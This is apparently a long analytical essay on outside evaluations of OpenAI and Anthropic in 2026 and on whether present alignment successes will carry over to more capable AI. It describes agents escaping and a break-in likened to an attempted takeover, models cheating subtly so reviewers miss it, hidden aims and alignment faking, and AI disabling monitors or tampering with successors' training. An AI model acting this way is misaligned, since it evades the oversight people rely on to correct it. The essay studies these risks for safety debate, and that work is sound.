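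A second exercise ran at OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August. METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to test the monitoring of OpenAI's internal agents. The researchers had unusually deep access, including to internal code, documents and some technical staff, and they found several previously unknown weaknesses. OpenAI received a 61-page report, but the public got only a broad summary. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* notes that OpenAI could redact the summary and that the evaluators could not independently reveal what it had removed. In this respect, their terms were worse than in some earlier evaluations.

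### How fast Anthropic is moving

METR's next large investigation covered only Anthropic and lasted from 12 August to 29 October. METR wanted to know whether the company's models were improving faster than before, how much of any speedup came from using AI to do the research, and whether anything was likely to slow progress. It examined the rapid progress on which it had based its warning in May, but did not retest whether agents could sustain a rogue deployment.

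Anthropic provided test scores for unreleased models, records of computing use and research efficiency, internal surveys, and about 15 interviews with staff on topics agreed in advance. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes the main estimate from METR's report of 5 November, which is that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had before, on a combined index of benchmarks. The 95% confidence interval was 1.5 to 2.8.

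METR's overall judgement was also that Anthropic's pace had doubled, though it would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's guess that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. If the pace has doubled, that would mean Anthropic would be moving at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI.

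Employees gave a much higher figure. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that in informal polls, users of Anthropic's best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average. METR treated these polls as very weak evidence, since staff had answered them with little effort. A faster employee also does not speed up the whole company to the same degree. If AI did half of all research work 12 times faster and left the other half unchanged, research overall would go only about 1.85 times faster.

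The estimate could be too high because the index covers well-specified tasks that are easy to grade, or because progress before October 2025 was unusually slow. METR saw no major bottleneck that would stop the acceleration within a year, but it was not confident about the bottlenecks, and its view of them had changed several times as it learned more.

Outsiders can check little of this. METR's full report ran to about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check. In a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces, he said the missing details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. The concern is reasonable, since a report meant to warn about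 rapid progress could speed it up. An assessor could avoid the problem by showing the full version to a government body in confidence, and thezvi suggests that Congress should demand to see it.

Even so, METR could say that Anthropic had removed evidence and whether its findings depended on that evidence. The evaluators at OpenAI could not do so that summer. METR also compared the public version of Anthropic's August Risk Report with a private version and other internal data. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports METR's conclusion that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". Nobody outside the company could have found this without access, and it is the clearest case of an assessor using that access to correct what a developer had told the public.

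### From a pledge to a pilot

While METR was still working at Anthropic, the company committed to embedded evaluators, outside researchers who would work inside the company with about the same access as its employees. This was the first of the three steps in Amodei's 12 September essay, which named METR as a suitable evaluator. Altman made the same promise for OpenAI and spoke of "employee-like access".

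McCandlish said in November that METR's study was separate from this pledge and had begun well before it, so by his own account the study does not fulfill the pledge. He did call it a good illustration of why evaluators are useful. The study shows what Anthropic was willing to share with outsiders in the same months, including interviews and unreleased models' scores, and how much it then withheld from the public. McCandlish also said the company would soon announce new safety and security measures.

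OpenAI announced its first embedded assessments on 16 November, with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI linked the assessments to its commitments under the White House Accord. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* says the announcement did not mention Altman's pledge.

The four organisations have quite different tasks and terms:

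| Assessor | Question | Length | Contact with staff | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Could models secretly work against their developers, and would safeguards detect it? | Four months | Mainly people OpenAI has approved | Two reports, which OpenAI may ask to redact |
| METR | How did models misbehave in OpenAI's largest RL run, and what did its own tests miss? | Covers one training run | None in the access that OpenAI listed | Terms not reported |
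| Transluce | How good and how complete are OpenAI's alignment tests? | Six weeks | People OpenAI has approved | No results on models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire | Can interpretability tools find and correct faults during training? | Not reported | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers | Findings as the work proceeds |

Apollo has the most ambitious assignment. Its team of six will examine four claims: that training did not reward models for undermining oversight, that strong tests do not provoke them to do so, that they have not tried it during internal use, and that their reasoning would reveal it if they did. The last claim supports the two before it, because finding no attempts is weak evidence if nobody could have detected one. Apollo will get unreleased models, versions saved during training, training data, and records of behaviour that OpenAI's monitors flagged.

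Apollo has also published the most detailed terms. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the removals affect its conclusions. It may publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. For example, an engineer might mention that a monitor had been switched off for a week. Apollo could report this if it found the outage in the logs. Otherwise it would have to ask OpenAI to confirm it, and could tell readers if OpenAI refused.

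METR will see saved versions of the models, records of what they did in training and tests, and the alerts from OpenAI's monitors. It can set its own priorities within the agreed limits. OpenAI says it has also agreed in principle to a broader assessment of its monitoring, but the two sides have not settled the scope of that assessment.

Transluce will check the tests that OpenAI relies on, so it might discover that a good score means less than it seems to. Goodfire will act more like a contractor, helping OpenAI's researchers monitor training and correct faults. This could make the models safer, but it is a weaker check on the company than an assessment written for the public.

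### The dispute over access

Critics mainly object that the assessors can see much less than an employee could, and few object to the choice of assessors. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors' scope was very narrow and that only two of the four seemed able to talk to staff at all. If an employee who is not on OpenAI's list approaches Apollo, Apollo must involve the company before discussing anything of substance. None of the assessors can read employees' messages to each other on Slack.

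These limits matter because outsiders can learn where to look from staff and their messages. An assessor who could read internal discussions might have noticed the warnings that OpenAI missed before the July attack, while one who received only selected models and records would have had to know what to ask for. thezvi adds that none of the four assignments covers whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules.

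Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI, reports that the company can in many cases approve each member of an assessor's team. OpenAI can also withhold information from Apollo if sharing it would be technically infeasible, create a security risk or expose intellectual property. In October, METR had proposed that assessors of unreleased models should ideally have access comparable to that of an employee studying the same questions. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's new assignment was narrower than what METR had proposed.

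The companies have some reason to be careful. According to The Straits Times, they worry that assessors could carry secrets to their rivals. Hackers can also target assessors. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen a key for using public models and later probed its systems, though it believes they got nothing sensitive. But OpenAI already reduced this risk in the summer exercise by accompanying the researchers on site and having them use its own devices, which never left the building. An assessor could read Slack under the same conditions, and OpenAI could still redact the report.

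OpenAI answered that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors and share what it learns. It said assessors can ask to speak to people not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the assessors were getting deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use. That is more access than most outside testers have had. The lack of standards does not explain why the company offered less than its chief executive had promised two months earlier.

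Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed made the same criticism, saying that the pilot's structure makes it easy for OpenAI to hide whatever it wants. All three had been closely involved in the outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack. thezvi writes that OpenAI ostensibly dismissed them for inappropriately sharing information during an outside collaboration on safety, and takes no position on whether the dismissal was justified.

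One of them, Mikita Balesni, wrote that in his last week at the company he had watched outside auditors negotiate for small improvements in access. He asked colleagues why the auditors had to negotiate after Altman's public commitment, and nobody had a good answer. The three have a grievance against their former employer, but the published terms support their main point about access. The dismissals could also weaken the pilot, whether or not OpenAI had good grounds for them. An employee who knows that three colleagues lost their jobs over dealings with outsiders may say less to an assessor, even in an approved conversation.

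thezvi welcomes the pilot as work that nobody forced OpenAI to arrange, and hopes it will lead to the access that Altman promised. OpenAI and Transluce intend to begin a second assessment in early 2027, lasting about eight weeks. It would cover more models and include information about how test results affect the decision to release them, which the first assessment leaves out.

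## Whether success on present models carries over to more capable ones

An assessor can examine only the models that a company has already built. To be optimistic about later, more capable models, one also needs a reason to think that what works now will keep working. Leike offers one in *Alignment is not solved*. His argument has four premises:

1. Simple corrections to training work on present models.
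2. Capability grows in steps small enough for developers to find and correct faults along the way.
3. People do not have to align a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human. They only have to build a trustworthy AI researcher about as good as themselves, whose work they can check.
4. That researcher can align its successors.

The conclusion depends on all four premises. If each had an independent 80% chance of being true, the chance that all four are true would be only about 41% (0.8⁴). The real figure may be higher because the premises are linked. Slower progress, for example, would also give people more time to check an AI researcher's work. One false premise would not by itself mean disaster, since people could still slow down or rely on monitoring. But someone can think each premise likely and still reasonably doubt the conclusion.

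### Corrections that work while people can read the results

The evidence supports the first premise well. A small amount of new training data nearly eliminated blackmail in Anthropic's audits, and AI agents later reduced ten other faults in small models. Even Evan Hubinger, who remains very worried, agrees that most current models are pretty well aligned. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, he imagines choosing between what Claude 3 Opus would want after long reflection and what an average person would. He thinks the choice would be close, but he would probably pick Claude.

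Hubinger doubts that this reveals much about future models. He uses a scale by Chris Olah, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, which compares the possible difficulty of alignment to building a steam engine, carrying out the Apollo programme, or solving P versus NP, a famous unsolved problem in mathematics. If developers only had to train away faults they can see, Hubinger would place alignment near the steam engine and expect them to succeed. He thinks the evidence so far does not rule out alignment being as hard as the Apollo programme.

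Leike himself gives a similar warning, saying that alignment is still "on easy mode". Developers rely on understanding a model's output to make training data, look for faults in transcripts and judge whether a correction worked. If a model cheats by deleting a test, a reviewer who can follow the code will mark this as cheating, and training can then discourage it. Nobody can do this for a model whose code no reviewer can follow. Leike expects work on such models to feel like raising a score on a test "that you can't look at and don't fully trust". He calls this the hard problem of alignment and says it is unsolved.

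Hubinger uses the term "outer alignment" for the problem of supervising a system smarter than its supervisor. He thinks developers have hardly faced this problem, because people can still understand a model's transcripts, even if a long one may take days to check. Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist who has also worked at OpenAI, seems to disagree. In *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs*, he says that models have arguably already passed the point where reliable human supervision could keep them safe, and that alignment has kept improving anyway because models can monitor other models.

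Both may be right. People already review too little of what models do to rely on their own reading, but they can usually still settle a disputed case by examining it closely. Barak's point suggests that progress can continue when people can't read everything. It doesn't show what happens when they can't settle disputed cases either.

### How training might produce hidden aims

Developers also need a model to behave well for the right reasons, so that it will go on doing so where nobody can check. Hubinger calls this inner alignment. In early 2024 he listed three ways it could fail and estimated the chance that each would become a catastrophic problem. He reviewed the list in November 2025:

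| How a model could become misaligned | Estimate in early 2024 | View in November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining alone gives it aims of its own | 5–10% | Now 1–5% |
| RL brings out a bad character that it can imitate | 10–15% | Seen so far only in an easy form |
| RL on long tasks in the world makes it seek power | 20–25% | The most worrying, and hardly met yet |

If the three sources of danger were independent, Hubinger's 2024 estimates would give a 32–43% chance that at least one became catastrophic. Changing only the estimate for pretraining lowers this to 29–39%. Pretraining on human text is a large part of why Dalrymple and Garriga-Alonso became hopeful, but it makes little difference to Hubinger's total because he never expected most of the danger to come from pretraining.

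He worries that RL could select a bad character from those a model can imitate. He thinks a model that blackmails people is easy to recognise because it resembles the villains in fiction about AI. But a model could instead imitate its best guess at how a real superintelligence would behave. A weak model does this badly, so RL does not favour that character. A more capable model might imitate it well enough for RL to favour it, and if the character were misaligned, it could be much better at hiding its misalignment.

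Training models on long tasks, such as running a business for several years, is dangerous because it favours lasting goals and the pursuit of resources and influence. A model with lasting goals has a reason to behave well during training, because bad behaviour would lead its developers to change those goals. Once it behaves well for this reason, training has no visible fault to correct, and its goals can drift anywhere. Hubinger saw little training on long tasks in 2025 but thought the industry was clearly moving towards it.

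Paul Christiano made a related objection in his Hinton Lectures of November 2026. He helped invent the technique of training models on human feedback, headed safety at the US government's AI testing office, and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, though he was speaking for himself. According to 80,000 Hours' summary, he argues that training produces models that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat, lie and manipulate people to get them. When developers penalise cheating, the models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly.

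An invented example shows how this could mislead a developer. A model cheats clumsily on 10% of tasks and subtly on 1%, and reviewers catch 90% of the clumsy cheating but only 10% of the subtle kind. After the developer penalises what it catches, the model cheats clumsily on 1% of tasks and subtly on 5%. Detected cheating falls by about 85%, from 9.1% of tasks to 1.4%, but actual cheating falls by only 45%, from 11% to 6%. Most of the remaining cheating is subtle, and reviewers usually miss it.

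A commenter on *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* offers the optimists' reply that producing a dangerous schemer would take far more selection than developers are likely to apply, because pretraining gives a model a benign starting point and RL selects only weakly for hidden aims. The commenter also argues that today's models do offer evidence about the hard problems, since they show that an intelligent system need not be a ruthless optimiser.

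This is a reasonable inference from present models, but it depends largely on how strong the selection is, and developers keep adding RL. OpenAI and Apollo's training against covert actions doesn't settle the matter, because the improvement was much smaller in realistic conversations than in their other tests. Hubinger would like researchers to train model organisms on long tasks now, which could show how much such training it takes before hidden aims appear. He also hopes interpretability will help. A more capable model can pretend more convincingly in a test, but he sees no clear reason why it should get better at not thinking about the fact that it is pretending.

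### Whether gradual progress leaves time to correct mistakes

The economics blogger Nicholas Decker compares alignment to aviation safety, where engineers fix problems one at a time without a grand theory of why aircraft crash. When they find that metal fatigue brought down a plane, they require inspections and move on to the next problem, often before it has killed anyone. Decker expects developers to make AI safe in the same way, and thinks that trying to solve alignment in advance is like planning how to stop flying saucers from crashing.

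In *Nicholas Decker In Hell*, Scott Alexander imagines this method being used on Decker himself. Demons enslave Decker and beat him whenever he makes a mistake or tries to escape. Most of them are less intelligent than he is and all are far slower, so he learns to flatter them and hand in passable work. The demons then plan to create about ten million human slaves, a thousand for every demon, and give them superhuman strength. The demons would be foolish to expect these slaves to stay obedient, even though they have corrected every fault they noticed.

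The story assumes part of its conclusion. Decker wanted to be free before the demons trained him, whereas a language model gets any wants it has from its training. Optimists would say developers are shaping those wants, not merely suppressing them. But the demons' records would look much the same in either case, with fewer mistakes and escape attempts each year.

Eliezer Yudkowsky (2026) makes a different objection in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (artificial superintelligence). He argues that making many small attempts within a project does not make the whole project repeatable. The founders of a shoe company can redesign a shoe as often as they like, but they get only one try at that company.

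NASA built its Viking 1 lander to receive software updates by radio, so that engineers on Earth could correct faults after it reached Mars. In November 1982 they sent an update to protect its ageing battery. The update overwrote the software that aimed the antenna, and NASA never regained contact, so it could not send another update to fix the mistake. An AI system could similarly prevent further corrections by disabling its monitors or tampering with the training of its successor.

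NASA lost another probe, Mars Observer, three days before it was due to enter orbit. The best explanation is that fuel vapours leaked and built up over eleven months in zero gravity, then exploded when the engine restarted. Engineers had experience from earlier missions and understood the physics, but no test on Earth had reproduced those conditions. Developers face the same difficulty if they want to know whether a model that behaves well while people can stop it will still behave well once people can't.

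Critics answer that developers do learn from one model to the next. One commenter on *Irretrievability* says this misses the point, and compares it to Alice asking Bob whether they will sell enough paintings to pay the rent, and Bob replying that paintings bring in money. Both sides agree that developers will learn something, but disagree about whether it will be enough.

Whether success on present models carries over to more capable ones depends partly on the speed of progress. Suppose a developer needs four months to understand and correct a serious fault, and a new generation of models arrives every eight months. The correction is ready halfway through the generation. If progress doubles in speed, the correction arrives at the same time as the next generation, and if it doubles again, the correction arrives a generation late. METR's estimate that Anthropic's pace has about doubled is therefore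 a reason to doubt that success will carry over, unless AI speeds up the corrections by as much.

*Quickly, There's No Time*, by the blogger thezvi, describes how forecasters reacted to that estimate. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, now expects an AI that can do all AI research better than people sometime in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down. One member, Eli Lifland, previously had a median forecast of about 2030. Thezvi puts the chance of this happening in 2027 somewhat below 50% and worries that some people are overreacting.

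Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares do not expect enough time for trial and correction. In *How to Stop AI From Killing Humanity*, Soares writes that if anyone builds smarter-than-human AI with anything like current techniques, the most likely result is that everyone dies. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), who run an AI company, object that Yudkowsky and Soares's book making this case offers hardly any empirical evidence. The objection has some force, because failed space missions show that a project with only one chance is hard, but not that AI is such a project. But nobody could collect examples of a disaster that kills everyone.

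Amodei gives a more specific reason to expect trouble when AI systems become more powerful than people. Transformer quotes him as writing that the range of things a system could do, including hiding its actions, "expands radically after that threshold". Even if developers approach that point in many small steps, the last step could give a model an option it never had before.

The break-ins of summer 2026 support both sides. OpenAI contained its agents, added monitoring and resumed work, which is how gradual correction should go. But *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) describes the same events as a series of late discoveries, from the first escapes in May to the fuller account in August. According to 80,000 Hours, Christiano thinks the Hugging Face attack developed almost as an attempted takeover would. The main difference was that the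 agents lacked the ambition to take over and did not see humans as obstacles.

### An AI researcher that people can check

Leike's plan aims only for a human-level AI researcher, which avoids the hardest version of the problem. He thinks one is close, and reports that Claude models since 3.7 Sonnet have passed the research brainstorming interview used by Anthropic's alignment team. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research adds some support from outside the company. He told Transformer that basic methods for using AI to help people supervise stronger AI had worked better than he expected, although developers had put less effort into them than he had hoped.

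AI may not stay at human level for long, though. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), a paper by Yudkowsky's institute, gives the example of Go. Within about a year, AI went from never having won a match against any human professional to never losing one to the strongest. If alignment research went the same way, AI would roughly match human researchers for only a few months before it began to produce work they could not follow.

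AI will probably not improve at research quite as it did at Go, which has one clear measure of success that training can keep raising. In 2026, AI agents were already very fast at engineering but still poor at deciding which ideas deserved more work. AI systems that do research may therefore be better than people in some ways and worse in others for a long time. People could supply the judgement these systems lack, but they would need to catch the systems' errors in the fuzzy tasks where human judgement is unreliable. Copies of a model may also all make the same error.

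Hubinger calls the plan very good and wants companies to follow it. He gives four reasons why people must still work on the hard problems themselves:

- Automation is gradual, so alignment research will probably still need many people when the hard problems arrive.
- Developers may have to solve some of those problems to make the AI researcher trustworthy.
- People who have not worked on the hard problems won't know what to ask of an AI researcher or how to judge its progress.
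- In a race between companies, the AI researcher may get too little time to finish.

Barak rejects the idea that present models are aligned well enough to take over alignment research. He thinks the field needs ways to turn more computing power into better honesty, better monitoring and better control of large numbers of agents, rather than one clever idea that an AI could supply. Finding those ways will take many rounds of experiments. AI can help with these, but meanwhile companies will keep using their models for increasingly important work. He thinks the stakes are already rising faster than alignment is improving, so waiting for a solution would let the gap grow.

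One reply is that an AI researcher could be useful without being fully trustworthy. AI control tries to achieve this by making it very difficult for a misaligned model to sabotage the research it is doing. Hubinger supports control as a second line of defence. He expects it to work only up to some level of capability, so it would give people more time with a useful AI researcher but not replace alignment.

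### Whether each generation can align the next

Leike argues that if people can work out how to align a superintelligence, an AI system that is as good at research as they are can too. The argument is convincing about ability, and many fast copies of such a system could do years of human work in much less time. But it gives no reassurance if the problem is too hard for people, or if the system has to solve it before a rival builds something more dangerous.

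Anthropic's August experiment, in which Claude Sonnet 5 made alignment training data for the more capable Opus 4.8, was a small preview of AI systems doing alignment research. But people chose the faults and the audit that measured them, whereas an AI doing such research later would have to decide for itself what to look for.

National Law Review's *When AI Runs Itself* reports statements by two AI labs, which it does not name. One has warned that misalignment could compound from one generation to the next, becoming more frequent and harder to understand until people lose control. The other has admitted that it does not yet know how to reach full self-improvement safely.

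A simple model shows why even a small fault could matter. Suppose that a model acts against its developers' intentions in a share *e*₀ of the decisions that nobody checks, and that this share is multiplied by *r* each time one generation trains the next. After *n* generations it will be

*eₙ* = *e*₀ × *rⁿ*

If *e*₀ is 1% and each generation halves the remaining misbehaviour (*r* = 0.5), the share after ten generations is about 0.001%. If each generation instead increases it by half (*r* = 1.5), the same 1% grows to about 58%.

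So far, misbehaviour scores have mostly fallen between generations, as they would if *r* were below 1. But people chose and checked the corrections, and the scores cover only what auditors could detect. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi expects each cycle to produce a more misaligned model once AI systems do all the research. No experiment has followed several generations of AI that trained each other without people correcting the results, so there is little evidence about whether misalignment would shrink or grow under those conditions.

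Hubinger proposes making good behaviour stable, so that training pulls a model back towards it after a small error. In the formula, this would keep *r* below 1. He suggests teaching a model in detail what being aligned means and then training it on the parts that people can easily check, in the hope that it picks up the rest. The model in Anthropic's 2025 auditing game picked up bad habits this way, and the same process might also teach good ones.

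### Which disagreements are about facts

Evidence could eventually settle much of this dispute. Researchers can test how much RL it takes to produce hidden aims, how quickly developers correct faults, and whether errors shrink when one model trains another. People who answer these questions differently will naturally give different probabilities of catastrophe. But their published figures also differ because they describe different events under different conditions:

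| Who | Estimate | Of what | On what condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soares | The most likely outcome | Everyone dies | Someone builds smarter-than-human AI with roughly current techniques |
| Christiano | About a coin flip | AI systems take control from people | Developers build AI as fast and as easily as they can |
| Hubinger | More than 10% | AI kills all humans within a decade | None stated |
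| Greenblatt | 7% | Existential catastrophe from misalignment | Political will for international coordination, and heavy investment in safety |
| Dalrymple | 5–8% | AI causes human extinction | No further progress in alignment research |

Hubinger gave his figure in September 2026, replying to a colleague who had resigned from Anthropic in protest, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Will ‘Coxon Day’ save us from AI destruction?* (2026). Christiano hopes the real probability of a takeover is much lower than 50%, because he doesn't expect the world to take the fastest and easiest route. He still considers the risk exceptionally high with realistic policies. He also says that any such number is subjective, since there are no similar past events to count.

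Greenblatt and Dalrymple give the closest figures in the table, but they have one of the largest factual disagreements. Greenblatt thinks the world could reduce the risk to about 7% if it tried hard. Dalrymple's January estimate gives roughly the same risk of extinction even if alignment research makes no more progress. Greenblatt calls risk "very elastic to how much people try", so his estimate for a careless world would be higher. Yudkowsky had little hope of such an effort even in 2022. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, recalls him writing that humanity was not going to solve alignment "or even try very hard".

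People who agree on a probability can also disagree about whether it is acceptable. Dalrymple, one of the most optimistic people in the table, calls 5–8% unacceptable. Stuart Russell, a professor of computer science who has long warned about AI, believes that safe AI is possible but that companies won't build it without regulation. According to Transformer, he said in December 2025 that companies must make their systems "millions of times safer" to match the risks society accepts from nuclear reactors or asteroid strikes.

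If the risk were 10% today, a millionfold reduction would bring it to one in ten million. Greenblatt's 7% would still be 700,000 times too high. By that standard, it would be wrong to go ahead even if all four of Leike's premises were probably true, because "probably" leaves far too much risk. Someone who expects AI to save many lives, or who thinks a less careful company would build it anyway, might accept a much higher risk.

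People who agree about the danger can still disagree about what to do. Christiano thinks the world should probably slow down now, until it has the security and institutions to stop later if it must. Barak considers society's lack of preparation the worst news about AI, and perhaps the best argument for a pause. But he opposes relying on one, because he thinks it is impractical and is not confident that governments would use the time well.
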